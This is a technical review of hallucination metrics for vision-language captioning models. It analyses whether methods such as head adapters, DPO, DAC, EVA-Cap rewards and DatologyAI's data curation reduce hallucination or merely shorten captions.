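An attention head determines how much the model draws on each earlier token, including the image tokens, as it writes the next one. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads. Sandhu and colleagues had the model caption 200 images and ranked the heads by how much their attention to the image dropped around hallucinated objects compared with real ones. They switched off candidate heads one at a time, measured how this changed the probability of the hallucinated words, and selected the 32 with the largest effect.

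They made two changes to these heads. The first is an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen model. The second is a controller that acts while the model writes. If g is the average share of attention that the 32 heads give to the image, the controller changes the score of every object word by

10 × min(0, g − 0.08)

It has no effect when g is at least 8%. The largest possible reduction is 0.8, which cuts the odds of an object word to about 45% of their original value.

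Only the adapter shortens captions. With the adapter alone, captions averaged 27.6 words and CHAIR_S was 26.5%. With the controller alone, captions averaged 62.1 words and CHAIR_S was 31.0%. The controller's drop in CHAIR_I was not statistically significant. In further tests with budgets of 64 and 128 tokens, the controller alone lowered CHAIR_S by only 1 to 2 points.

### Why short reference captions teach brevity

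The adapter learns through a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Here the preferred response is a human-written MSCOCO caption, usually a single sentence, and the rejected one is a longer caption by the model that contains a hallucination. The preferred caption is therefore both more accurate and shorter. For one pair, the standard loss is

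−log σ(β[log(π(w) ÷ π₀(w)) − log(π(l) ÷ π₀(l))])

where w is the preferred caption, l is the rejected one, π and π₀ are their probabilities under the trained and original models, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant.

The log-probability of a caption is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, including the end marker. If the model becomes more likely to stop after one sentence, the probability of the short caption rises and that of the long one, which continues past that point, falls. Both changes reduce the loss, even if the model is no better at recognising objects.

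Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, are more cautious about this effect. They studied text-only models and argue that when the preferred answer is shorter, DPO mainly discourages the longer one, which doesn't necessarily make the model favour short answers. Their argument compares the loss's derivatives with respect to the probabilities of whole answers, but the loss contains log-probabilities, and its derivatives with respect to those are equal in size for the two answers.

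More direct evidence comes from image descriptions. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of creating preference pairs for Qwen2-VL-7B. In the first, a correct hint about the objects in the image was added to get the preferred description, and a false hint to get the rejected one. In the second, both prompts contained a correct and a false hint. In the third, one sentence of a finished description was replaced with a false statement, and the model continued from there.

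| How the pairs were made | Preferred: average tokens | Rejected: average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One hint per prompt | 94.6 | 185.1 |
| Both hints in each prompt | 106.3 | 103.0 |
| False statement inserted | 173.4 | 172.1 |

Training only on pairs of the first kind cut caption length by more than 70%. All three kinds reduced hallucination, but in the example Khayatan and colleagues show, the other two left captions closer to their original length. Preference training therefore doesn't have to shorten captions, and matching the lengths within each pair seems to prevent much of the shortening.

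The final training set used all three kinds of description pair in equal numbers, so some of the length difference remained. In the version that weighted every pair equally, CHAIR_S fell from 37.8% to 23.4%, but CHAIR_I fell only from 6.63% to 5.94%. If errors are independent across object mentions, these scores correspond to a drop from about 6.9 mentions per caption to 4.4. The trained model probably names fewer objects, although the scores could be the same if its errors were concentrated in fewer captions.

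### The random-head control

To test whether the choice of heads matters, Sandhu and colleagues trained another adapter on 32 randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer and the same training pairs. On a separate set of 200 images, its CHAIR_S was 40.0%, no better than the unmodified model's. The adapter on the selected heads scored 10.0%.

The choice of heads matters, but the control doesn't show why. Both adapters were trained on the same short captions, and the results don't include the lengths of the captions they generated. If the random-head adapter still produced long captions, training the selected heads may simply be an effective way to make the model stop early. The researchers also caution that this test alone doesn't establish that the model relies more on the image.

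The 10.0% is also hard to reconcile with the 26.5% that the selected-head adapter scored on the main 400 images. The unmodified model did slightly worse on the 200 control images than on the main set, so the control images weren't easier. The gap is also too large to plausibly be due to chance. Some other setting probably differed between the two tests.

### Equal token budgets with unequal lengths

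Sandhu and colleagues then ran the models on the main 400 images with three token budgets. "Modified" here means with both the adapter and the controller.

| Token budget | Unmodified: words | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Modified: words | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 27.9 | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5 | 13.8 | 29.6 | 23.0 | 9.6 |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.2 | 17.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 9.2 |

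The relative reduction in CHAIR_S grows from 23% at a limit of 64 tokens to 58% at a limit of 128. The researchers conclude that writing less can't explain the entire reduction. But the modified model writes about half as many words as the unmodified one at every token limit.

They also suggest that the unmodified model drifts away from the image as it writes more, while the modified model does not. The flat scores are weak evidence for this. Even at 128 tokens, the modified captions average fewer than 44 words, so most of them probably end before the drift would become noticeable.

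The headline results probably come from an 80-token budget too. For all three modified versions, the scores and lengths are identical to those at 80 tokens. The unmodified model's average of 61.1 words is also close to its 60.8 words at 80 tokens and far from its 84.2 at 128. With enough tokens to finish, the unmodified model would have written longer captions with a higher CHAIR_S. Its CHAIR_I is 15.6% in the headline comparison but 13.8% at 80 tokens. Relative to 13.8%, the method reduces CHAIR_I by 31% instead of 38.5%.

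The runs may also differ in more than their token limits. With greedy decoding, a higher limit can't shorten a caption or remove a hallucinated object from its opening. Yet the adapter alone averaged 28.4 words at 64 tokens and 27.6 at 80, and its CHAIR_S fell from 26.5% at 80 tokens to about 22% at 128. Small differences in the modified model's results between token limits therefore mean little.

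### Comparing captions of similar length

The paper's results include one fairly close match in caption length, although it doesn't compare the models at equal length. At 64 tokens, the unmodified captions average 49.5 words, with a CHAIR_S of 28.0% and a CHAIR_I of 10.7%. At 128 tokens, the modified captions average 43.7 words, with scores of 21.5% and 9.2%. In this comparison, the modified captions score 23% lower on CHAIR_S and 14% lower on CHAIR_I, compared with 58% and 49% lower when both models have 128 tokens.

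The modified model's CHAIR_I lies within the unmodified model's 95% confidence interval of 8.6% to 12.7%. This doesn't prove that the error rates are equal, and a paired test on the same images might detect a difference. The modified model's CHAIR_S is below the unmodified model's interval of 23.8% to 32.3%, but the modified model's captions are still about six words shorter.

The risk per word gives a way to adjust for those six words. Suppose each additional word has the same small risk, h, of introducing a caption's first hallucinated object. The share of captions that are still clean after L words is then e^(−hL). For the unmodified model, 72% of captions are clean at 49.5 words and about 48.8% at 84.2 words, so

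- up to 49.5 words: h = −ln(0.72) ÷ 49.5 = 0.0066, or 0.66% per word
- from 49.5 to 84.2 words: h = −ln(0.488 ÷ 0.72) ÷ 34.7 = 0.0112, or 1.12% per word

If the risk had stayed at 0.66% per word, CHAIR_S would have reached about 43% at 84.2 words instead of 51.2%. The extra words therefore account for about 15 of the 23 points by which CHAIR_S rose, and the higher risk per word accounts for the other 8. The 80-token run suggests that the risk rises early, since it is already about 1.11% per word between 49.5 and 60.8 words.

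This calculation assumes that every caption has the average length, that the risk is constant within each stretch, and that the longer captions begin with the same text as the shorter ones, as greedy decoding should ensure. The risk per word could rise only because later sentences name more objects. However, CHAIR_I also rises, from 10.7% to 17.9%, which suggests that the mentions become less reliable.

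At 0.66% per word, the unmodified model would have a CHAIR_S of about 25% at 43.7 words. The modified model's 21.5% is better by less than 4 points, or about 15 of the 400 captions. With the 64-token budget, the modified captions average 27.9 words. At that length, the unmodified model would score about 17%, which is better than the modified model's 21.5%.

These estimates show little sign that the method consistently helps at equal word counts, but they may understate its benefit. In the headline comparison, its captions were half as long but recall fell by only about a tenth, so they probably name more objects per word. A short caption that covers a whole scene has more chances to be wrong than the first 28 words of a long one.

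The same calculation can help evaluate methods that shorten captions only slightly. Sandhu and colleagues also tested SPIN, which suppresses attention heads that pay little attention to the image. At 128 tokens, SPIN lowered CHAIR_S from 51.2% to 47.5%, while captions shrank from 84.2 words to 78.2. At a relative drop of 1.12% per word, the shorter length alone would lower CHAIR_S to about 48%. CHAIR_I barely changed, so SPIN's apparent benefit may come almost entirely from shorter captions.

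### Length figures for other methods

Shorter captions don't always have better scores. *BTS* (2026) tested a decoding method that contrasts the model's predictions with those it makes without the image. When applied at every step, the method cut captions from 83.6 words to 69.8, but CHAIR_I got worse. An improvement that comes with shorter captions is therefore worth checking, but it may still be real.

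Other studies report average length alongside hallucination scores, so such a check is possible. *FADE* (2026) weakens part of one layer in LLaVA-1.5. At its strongest setting, CHAIR_S fell from 49.8% to 46.6% and average length fell from 101.2 to 98.6. If those lengths are in words and the risk of 1.12% per word also holds for this model, shorter captions account for about 1.5 points of the 3.2-point drop in CHAIR_S.

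Alvi and colleagues report caption length for their method, EGDR (entropy-gated dynamic rectification). EGDR adds a fixed correction to the model's internal state whenever a risk score passes a threshold, and lowers the threshold when the model was uncertain about the previous token. A simpler version keeps the threshold constant.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Words | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.1 | 53.0 | 15.3 |
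| Constant threshold | 88.4 | 32.0 | 14.3 |
| EGDR | 87.6 | 29.0 | 13.6 |

Captions with EGDR are 9% shorter. Even at 1.12% per word, that would lower CHAIR_S only to about 48%, so shortening explains little of the drop to 29%. The 11% fall in CHAIR_I is also too small to explain it. EGDR must make captions name fewer objects for their length, or concentrate the errors in fewer captions. We can't tell which from the word counts, and Alvi and colleagues suggest that future tests also measure coverage. The comparison between the two thresholds is cleaner, because the captions differ by less than one word on average. It supports a small benefit from varying the threshold, though the results have no confidence intervals.

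DARES, the method in *Tell Models Where to Deviate*, changed caption length the least. It adds visual information to the model's internal states when attention departs from its initial pattern over the image. On AMBER, captions shrank by only 1.6%, from 75.6 words to 74.5. There, DARES lowered the share of hallucinated mentions in LLaVA-1.5's captions from 7.3% to 2.9%, while coverage barely changed, from 50.9% to 50.3%.

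The length figure may not apply to the paper's other results. On MSCOCO, CHAIR_S fell from 52.2% to 27.8% for LLaVA-1.5, but that test used a different prompt and the paper doesn't report its caption lengths. On Qwen2.5-VL, the AMBER hallucination rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8% while coverage dropped from 64.8% to 56.4%, so captions that describe less of the image may explain more of the improvement there.

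Sandhu and colleagues did not run the control they consider most important, a comparison at fully matched length. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, ran a similar test on public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other groups had trained on preference pairs. Lee made the original model stop earlier by adding a constant to the score of its end marker, chosen so that its captions matched those of each trained model in either length or recall.

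For three of the trained models, stopping the original model's captions early to match their length reproduced only 0%, 14% and 22% of the reduction in CHAIR_I. Stopping early to match their recall reproduced 61%, 77% and 86%. The trained models had learned to name fewer kinds of object without writing much less. One of them, RLAIF-V, wrote slightly longer captions than the original model (93.4 words against 89.7) but named an average of 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. When Lee made the three models write more, at least 94% of the object mentions they added were of objects already in the caption.

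## Counting errors per token and within length bands: the DAC and EVA-Cap studies

Matching captions by length usually means generating new captions or cutting existing ones. Researchers can instead keep the captions as they are and either divide the number of errors by the number of tokens or compare only captions within the same range of lengths. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses per-token rates to check its method, DAC. *EVA-Cap*, the study of captions for videos with sound, uses both approaches. The per-token rates support the claim that DAC reduces hallucination, but in the EVA-Cap study they seem to favour wordier captions over more accurate ones. EVA-Cap's comparisons within length bands use captions of different videos, and probably include few short captions from one of the two models.

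### Hallucinated objects per 100 tokens

DAC changes a model's internal states as the model writes. Yu and colleagues found that these states changed more abruptly around hallucinated objects than around real ones, both between consecutive layers and between consecutive tokens. When the change between layers exceeds a threshold, DAC adds a fifth of the previous layer's state to the current one. When the change between tokens exceeds a threshold, DAC moves the current state 30% of the way back towards the previous token's state.

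On LLaVA-1.5, DAC lowered both CHAIR scores considerably, but it also made captions 11% shorter. Yu and colleagues therefore calculated two rates of hallucinated mentions per 100 tokens:

pooled rate = 100 × Σhₙ ÷ ΣTₙ

average over captions = (100 ÷ N) × Σ(hₙ ÷ Tₙ)

Here hₙ is the number of hallucinated object mentions in caption n, Tₙ is its number of tokens, and N is the number of captions.

| LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | Average length | Pooled rate | Average over captions |
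|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.6 | 13.3 | 80.6 | 99.7 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| With DAC | 28.2 | 7.3 | 72.0 | 88.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The pooled rate fell by 48% and the average of the per-caption rates by 36%. The two differ because pooling gives long captions more weight. Suppose a 50-token caption has no hallucinated objects and a 150-token caption has three. The pooled rate is 3 in 200 tokens, or 1.5 per 100. The per-caption rates are 0 and 2 per 100, which average 1.0. If each caption had one hallucinated object instead, the pooled rate would be 1.0 and the average 1.33.

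The pooled rate is higher than the average per-caption rate when longer captions have more errors per token, as they do for the unmodified model. With DAC the pooled rate is lower than the average, so longer captions have fewer errors per token. This may be because DAC works best in long captions, where there are more late errors to remove. A few captions that ran on with repetitive text could also have lowered the pooled rate, and the averages aren't enough to rule this out.

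The pooled rate is also closely related to CHAIR_I:

hallucinated mentions per token = CHAIR_I × object mentions per token

Dividing the pooled rate by CHAIR_I gives about 8.4 object mentions per 100 tokens without DAC and 7.9 with it. DAC's captions name objects almost as densely, so nearly all of the improvement per token comes from a smaller share of mentions being wrong, which CHAIR_I already measures. The per-token rate mainly confirms that DAC didn't fill its captions with text that names no objects.

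Yu and colleagues conclude that shorter captions don't fully explain the improvement. Cutting off the unreliable end of a caption also lowers its hallucination rate per token, so dividing by length isn't enough to establish this. But the captions shrank too little to explain the result. If the average lengths are in tokens, hallucinated mentions fell from about 1.12 per caption to 0.52, while captions lost 10.8 tokens. That many tokens would usually contain about 0.9 object mentions, and two thirds of those mentions would have to be wrong to account for the drop. In the same test, OPERA shortened captions by 7% without improving either CHAIR score.

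DAC also removes correct mentions, a loss that neither per-token rate measures. By the same calculation, its captions lost about 1.2 correct mentions for every hallucinated mention they lost, which fits the drop in recall from 80.6% to 72.0%.

### False events in video captions

*EVA-Cap* measures hallucination on a test set from *video-SALMONN 2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The set has 483 videos of 30 to 60 seconds, each with a list of its events, including speech and other sounds. The lists average 34.2 events. A language model compares a caption with the list and counts the events the caption omits, those it describes wrongly, and those it includes that aren't on the list.

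miss rate = missing events ÷ events on the list

hallucination rate = (wrongly described events + unlisted events) ÷ events on the list

Unlike CHAIR_I, this hallucination rate divides errors by a number fixed for each video, so adding a false event to a caption raises the rate but adding a true one doesn't lower it. A true detail can even count as a hallucination if the annotators left it off the list.

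Models whose captions include little detail have low hallucination rates. HumanOmniV2 has the lowest in EVA-Cap's comparison, at 12.3%, but it misses 49.2% of the events. Tang and colleagues saw the same pattern in VideoLLaMA 3, with a hallucination rate of 11.6% and a miss rate of 44.9%, and attributed it to short captions.

Together, the two rates imply that between 17.1% and 20.6% of the events in EVA-Cap's captions are false. For every 100 listed events, the captions leave out 17.6 and describe the other 82.4, rightly or wrongly. They contain 17.0 false events. If all of these are wrong descriptions of listed events, 17.0 of the 82.4 events in the captions are false, or 20.6%. If all of them are unlisted events, the captions describe 99.4 events, of which 17.1% are false.

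| Model | Hallucination rate (%) | Miss rate (%) | Share of described events that are false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanOmniV2 | 12.3 | 49.2 | 19.5–24.2 |
| DiaDem | 15.5 | 21.1 | 16.4–19.6 |
| EVA-Cap | 17.0 | 17.6 | 17.1–20.6 |

HumanOmniV2's low hallucination rate therefore seems to come from describing fewer events, not from describing them more accurately. DiaDem (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a captioning model trained to report who says what, has a slightly lower hallucination rate than EVA-Cap but misses more events.

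These rates also depend on the judge. Tang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge and reported a hallucination rate of 21.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The DiaDem study followed *AVoCaDO* (2025) in using GPT-4.1 and reported 15.4% for the same model. Other settings may have differed too, but this difference is much larger than the gap between DiaDem and EVA-Cap.

### Rewards for completeness and precision

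The EVA-Cap researchers first trained their model on 63,000 video captions, then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight captions for each video, another language model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring captions more likely. One reward was for completeness, the share of reference events that a caption covers. This reward doesn't penalise false events, so a model can earn a higher reward by writing longer captions.

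Training with the completeness reward increased average caption length from 633.0 to 748.2 tokens, while false events per 1,000 tokens went from 8.2 to 8.1. The hallucination rate after training was 17.7%, or about 6.05 false events per caption (17.7% of 34.2). Working backwards from the per-token figure gives a rate of about 15.2% before training. The hallucination rate therefore rose by about 2.5 points, although the rate per token barely changed.

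The researchers attribute the increase largely to longer, more comprehensive descriptions. This seems reasonable, since they also report that the captions covered substantially more events. A level error rate per token is mildly encouraging, because errors usually become more frequent as captions get longer.

They then added a reward for precision, the share of events in the model's caption that the reference caption supports. Both versions in this comparison were trained with half the usual amount of reinforcement learning.

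| Reward | Average tokens | Hallucination rate (%) | False events per 1,000 tokens | Miss rate (%) | Share of described events that are false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 748.2 | 17.7 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 17.9–21.9 |
| Completeness and precision | 624.5 | 16.2 | 8.9 | 20.9 | 17.0–20.5 |

The precision reward lowered the hallucination rate but raised the rate per token. EVA-Cap interprets this as a sign that the reward makes the model more conservative but not more faithful at a given length. The final model does not use it.

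The last column, calculated as before, suggests that the precision reward slightly lowered the share of described events that were false. This assumes that false events divide between wrong descriptions and unlisted events in similar proportions for both versions. The rate per token still rose because the captions became more concise, with 17% fewer tokens but only about 2% to 3% fewer described events. False events fell by 8%, more than described events but less than tokens.

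The improvement is only about one percentage point, and the results have no confidence intervals. The precision reward removed about 0.5 false events per video but also caused the model to miss about 0.65 more real ones. When another model answered questions using only the captions, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 51.6%. Leaving out the precision reward may have been the right choice, but the higher rate per token is a poor reason for it.

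### Padding and the rate per token

A model can lower its hallucination rate per token without correcting anything. A 100-token caption with one hallucinated object has a rate of 1.0 per 100 tokens. If the model adds 50 tokens about the mood of the scene, the rate falls to 0.67, though the false object is still there. CHAIR_S and CHAIR_I don't change, because the new text mentions no objects.

Yu and colleagues' results for VCD appear to include a real case. VCD is a decoding method that contrasts a model's predictions for the original image with those for a distorted copy.

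| Qwen-VL-Chat | Average length | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 17.6 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 53.4 |
| With VCD | 115.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 47.9 |

VCD made captions 6.6 times as long, but they covered fewer of the objects and a larger share of their mentions were wrong. VCD would probably still produce fewer false mentions per token. CHAIR_S less than doubled, so the rate per token would fall unless captions with a hallucination contained, on average, at least 3.4 times as many false mentions as before.

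*Parallelized Autoregressive Decoding for Omni-Modal Dense Video Captioning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning made video captions 2.5 times as long without improving their quality. Repetition can also make captions longer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIGEONS* that a model that captions a long video one clip at a time may keep reintroducing people and scenes it has already described.

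DAC's rates count only hallucinated objects, so the extra text can lower them even when it is false. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, also lists errors in attributes, numbers, written text, relations, locations and directions. If a model correctly mentions a car but gets its colour wrong, DAC counts the extra words as tokens but doesn't count the error.

Rates per token can also be unfair to long captions. Dividing by length assumes that errors grow in proportion to it, but *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* and other studies found that hallucinations become more common later in a caption. As with CHAIR_I, a model can therefore get a worse rate just by writing more. Because padding lowers the rate and late errors raise it, we can't tell from the rate alone whether it favours longer or shorter captions.

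### EVA-Cap and DiaDem in three length bands

*EVA-Cap* also compares its model's hallucination rate with DiaDem's within three bands of caption length, measured in tokens. Both models had a limit of 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Under 700 tokens | 700–999 tokens | 1,000–2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-Cap | 17.4 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| DiaDem | 18.6 | 17.7 | 14.9 |

EVA-Cap has the lower rate in the short and middle bands, while DiaDem has the lower rate in the longest. The researchers conclude that EVA-Cap is more reliable when it writes compact captions but lags behind strong models in long ones.

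The number of captions in each band matters here, but the study doesn't report it. DiaDem's overall hallucination rate is 15.5%, close to its 14.9% in the longest band. If the overall rate is an average of the same caption scores, between 79% and 84% of DiaDem's captions must be in that band, leaving only about 80 to 100 of the 483 captions in the other two combined.

EVA-Cap's advantage in those two bands, 1.2 and 0.9 percentage points, is therefore uncertain. With 50 captions in a band, the standard error of DiaDem's rate would be about 1 point even if false events occurred independently. The 2.1-point gap in the longest band is based on more DiaDem captions, but the number of EVA-Cap captions there is unknown.

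Combining the bands into one ranking also requires choosing how much weight to give each. A simple average of the three rates is 17.07 for both models. Weighting the bands by how often DiaDem writes captions of each length favours DiaDem, while giving more weight to short captions favours EVA-Cap.

A more basic problem is that the models' captions in a band describe different videos. If DiaDem writes 600 tokens about a video and EVA-Cap writes 800, the two captions go into different bands and the study never compares them directly. DiaDem rarely writes short captions, and those it does write may come from videos that are unusually simple or hard to follow, or that contain little speech.

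This selection might explain why DiaDem's rate falls with length, the opposite of the usual pattern. Videos with more events probably get longer captions, and they also have longer reference lists. Four false events are 20% of a 20-event list but 10% of a 40-event list. The rate could therefore be lower in longer bands even if captions in every band contained the same number of false events. EVA-Cap's rate is nearly flat, so the effect must be weaker for that model or something else must offset it.

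Length bands can also mix outputs from different models. In their chest radiograph study, Wang and Li found hallucinations in 59.1% of the shortest fifth of outputs but only 34.6% of the next fifth, which they attribute to BiomedCLIP's short outputs. Because the difference comes largely from one model, it is weak evidence that very short answers are generally riskier than slightly longer ones.

Captions within a band can still differ greatly in length. The longest band in the EVA-Cap study runs from 1,000 to 2,048 tokens, so one model's captions could be nearly twice as long as the other's. Narrower bands would match lengths more closely but leave even fewer captions in each.

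Comparing only videos for which both models' captions fall in the same band would match the videos as well as the approximate lengths. But about four fifths of DiaDem's captions exceed 1,000 tokens, so few of the remaining pairs would be short. Regression can use all the captions and adjust for both length and differences between videos.

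## Adjusting for length by regression: the DatologyAI study

Regression adjustment for length comes from tests of text-only chatbots. AlpacaEval has a language model judge whether a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions are better than a baseline model's, and the judge tends to prefer long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) fitted a logistic regression to the judgments, with terms for the model, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction, then used it to predict how often the model would win if both answers were the same length. Before the adjustment, one GPT-4 model's win rate varied from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked for concise or detailed answers. The adjustment narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, rose from 0.94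 to 0.98, though this could be chance (p = 0.07). Arena, which runs that ranking, adjusts for length and formatting in a similar way. The adjustment doesn't fix a judge's other weaknesses. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reached an adjusted win rate of 86.5% by giving the same irrelevant answer to every instruction.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* uses regression to adjust for length in evaluating vision-language models. Its publisher, DatologyAI, sells tools for curating training data, and the study concludes that curated data makes models briefer and more accurate. The main result is about accuracy on 18 benchmarks rather than hallucination in captions, though a smaller audit in the appendix covers captions.

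### A gap of 17.55 points at equal length

The researchers trained pairs of models with about 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. In each pair, they trained the baseline model on the public MAmmoTH-VL dataset and the curated model on DatologyAI's curated version of it. Training was otherwise the same. The benchmarks test skills such as reading documents, counting objects and locating them in an image, and most call for short answers.

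The researchers fitted this logistic regression to about a million responses:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + c × curated + f(tokens) + benchmark + scale

Here p is the probability that a response is correct, and "curated" is 1 for the curated model and 0 for the baseline. The function f is a smooth curve that describes how accuracy varies with the number of output tokens. The last two terms account for differences in benchmark difficulty and model size.

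The coefficient c is in log-odds, so its effect in percentage points depends on the starting probability. If c were 1, a 50% chance of a correct answer would rise to 73%, but a 95% chance would rise only to 98%. The researchers therefore calculated an average marginal effect. They predicted the probability of a correct answer for each response with "curated" set to 1 and again with it set to 0, then averaged the differences across all responses. The result was 17.55 percentage points in favour of the curated models, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.33 to 21.77. Separate regressions gave 16.7 points for the 1B pair, 15.6 for 2B and 21.2 for 4B.

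The unadjusted gap was 17.1 points, so adjusting for length made almost no difference. Both models mostly write very short answers, and the fitted curve is nearly flat in that range. This is good evidence that shorter answers didn't produce the accuracy gain, but it provides little evidence about tasks where length matters more, such as captioning.

DatologyAI's earlier paper, *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), reported an average gain of 11.7 points over 20 benchmarks. The length adjustment doesn't account for the larger figure in the new study. The regression counts every response equally, so large benchmarks have more weight, and some of the scoring differs.

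In a simple average over the 18 benchmarks, 59% of the gap at both 2B and 4B comes from four benchmarks that ask a model to point to an object or draw a box around it. The 4B baseline often failed to produce valid boxes. Without these four benchmarks, the gap falls from 13.1 points to 6.9 at 2B and from 20.7 to 10.9 at 4B. On the two caption benchmarks, the curated model's average advantage was only 2.6 points at 2B and 7.3 at 4B.

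The regression also has no term for each question's difficulty, whereas AlpacaEval's has one for each instruction. If a model writes more about difficult images, some of the effect of difficulty will look like an effect of length. Comparisons within length bands have the same problem. The problem matters little for the curated and baseline models, because length had little effect on their scores, but it could matter a great deal for captions.

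### Fewer characters, but almost as many claims

The caption audit compares the two 2B models on DetailCaps, a benchmark of 4,870 images with three reference captions each. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the references, although the paper calls them human. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each of the 2B models' captions into factual claims and checked them against the references. It counted a claim as hallucinated if a reference contradicted it, or if it named something that should be visible but that no reference mentions. Precision is the share of claims that the references support, leaving out other claims they don't address, such as those about mood.

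| 2B model | Characters per caption | Hallucinated mentions per caption | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,449 | 2.45 | 81.5 |
| Curated | 993 | 1.98 | 83.3 |

The curated model's captions were 59% shorter and had 19% fewer hallucinated mentions. To find out why, the researchers split the change into an effect of length and an effect of the error rate:

change = (n_c − n_b) × r_b + n_c × (r_c − r_b)

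Here n is the number of characters, r is the number of hallucinated mentions per character, and the subscripts stand for the curated and baseline models. The length effect is −1.46 mentions per caption and the rate effect is +0.99, for a total of −0.47. The researchers conclude that the curated model hallucinates less because its captions are shorter, and they describe its grounding per character as essentially the same as the baseline's.

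That description is inconsistent with the study's own figures. The curated model has 1.99 hallucinated mentions per 1,000 characters, about twice the baseline's 1.00. If the two rates were similar, the rate effect would be close to zero.

The two models hallucinate at similar rates per claim, about 18.5% for the baseline and 16.7% for the curated model. Dividing the hallucinated mentions per caption by these rates gives roughly 13.2 claims per baseline caption and 11.9 per curated caption. These are estimates, because the published precision may be an average over captions. They imply that the curated captions make only about 10% fewer claims in 59% less text. The paper's wording probably confuses characters with claims.

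Measuring length in claims instead of characters also changes the conclusion about brevity. The same formula then attributes 0.26 of the 0.47-mention reduction to making fewer claims and 0.21 to getting a smaller share of them wrong, so brevity explains only about half of the improvement. The difference in precision is small, but it is about 4.5 times the standard deviation between training runs.

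The per-character split is also sensitive to which model's error rate is used for the length effect, which is an arbitrary choice. With the curated model's rate instead of the baseline's, the length effect becomes −2.90 and the rate effect becomes +2.43. The same switch barely changes the per-claim split, which becomes −0.23 and −0.24.

Character count is an even worse predictor of the number of claims when models write in very different styles. Captions from Qwen3.5-4B averaged 5,229 characters and 18 claims, while those from InternVL3.5-4B averaged 752 characters and 13.3 claims. Some of Qwen3.5-4B's extra text is reasoning about how to describe the picture.

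This had a large effect on an alternative score the researchers tried, which checks how many of a caption's words appear in the references. Across 14 models, hallucination measured this way had a rank correlation of 0.94 with length, and Qwen3.5-4B ranked last. With the language model as judge, the correlation was close to zero and Qwen3.5-4B ranked first. The word score counts words such as "identify" and "analysis" as unsupported content, so it penalises Qwen3.5-4B for its reasoning text.

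The judge doesn't see the image, so it may count a true detail as hallucinated if the references omit it, or accept a false one if the AI models that wrote the references made the same mistake. The researchers checked 200 of its judgments against the images and found it mostly reliable, but they don't claim to overturn earlier research that compared captions directly with images. A near-zero correlation across 14 models is also compatible with each model making errors more often later in its captions.

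### Models with too little overlap in length

A regression can compare models at equal length only if both have written responses of similar length. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, call this requirement positivity and the range where it holds the region of common support. The DatologyAI researchers required at least 10% of one model's responses to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the other's response lengths.

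The comparison between Qwen3.5-4B and the curated 4B model didn't meet this condition. Qwen3.5-4B's median response was 626 tokens long, while the curated model's was 3. Only 2.2% of Qwen3.5-4B's responses fell within the curated model's central range, and 6.7% of the curated model's responses fell within Qwen3.5-4B's. The software could still produce an adjusted gap, but the result would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, so the researchers left this pair out of the main comparison.

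By default, Qwen3.5-4B writes out its reasoning before it answers. Turning this off would produce shorter responses and might make a comparison possible, though the researchers expect that it would also reduce accuracy. Seven other models met the condition:

| Compared with the curated model | Overlap (%) | Curated model's advantage at equal length (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron-Isaac-2B | 18 | +2.4 |
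| InternVL3.5-2B | 26 | +9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48 | −7.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 53 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 81 | −4.5 |
| InternVL3-2B | 86 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 89 | −3.9 |

The 10% threshold is lenient. With an overlap of 18%, more than four fifths of one model's responses lie outside the other's central range.

Even a large overlap can be misleading, because these figures pool all the benchmarks. As Igelström and colleagues explain, positivity has to hold for every combination of the variables in the regression, which here includes each benchmark. The curated models write a few tokens on most tasks and much more only when captioning. A 200-token response from the curated 4B model is therefore probably a caption, while one from Qwen3.5-4B may be the answer to a multiple-choice question. A study of captions would need to check the overlap on the captioning task, preferably on similar images.

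### Length as part of a model's behaviour

Even with good overlap, a length-adjusted score describes a hypothetical case in which the models write captions of the same length. Training can change how much a model writes, which changes how many errors it makes. Length is then a mediator, an intermediate step between training and errors. Adjusting for it removes the part of training's effect that passes through length and leaves the direct effect.

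The direct effect can be larger or smaller than the total effect. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data on education and breast cancer. Women with more education had a risk 2 percentage points higher, but adjusting for smoking raised the difference to 13 points. In the simulation, education also lowered the risk by reducing smoking, and the adjustment removed this benefit from the estimate.

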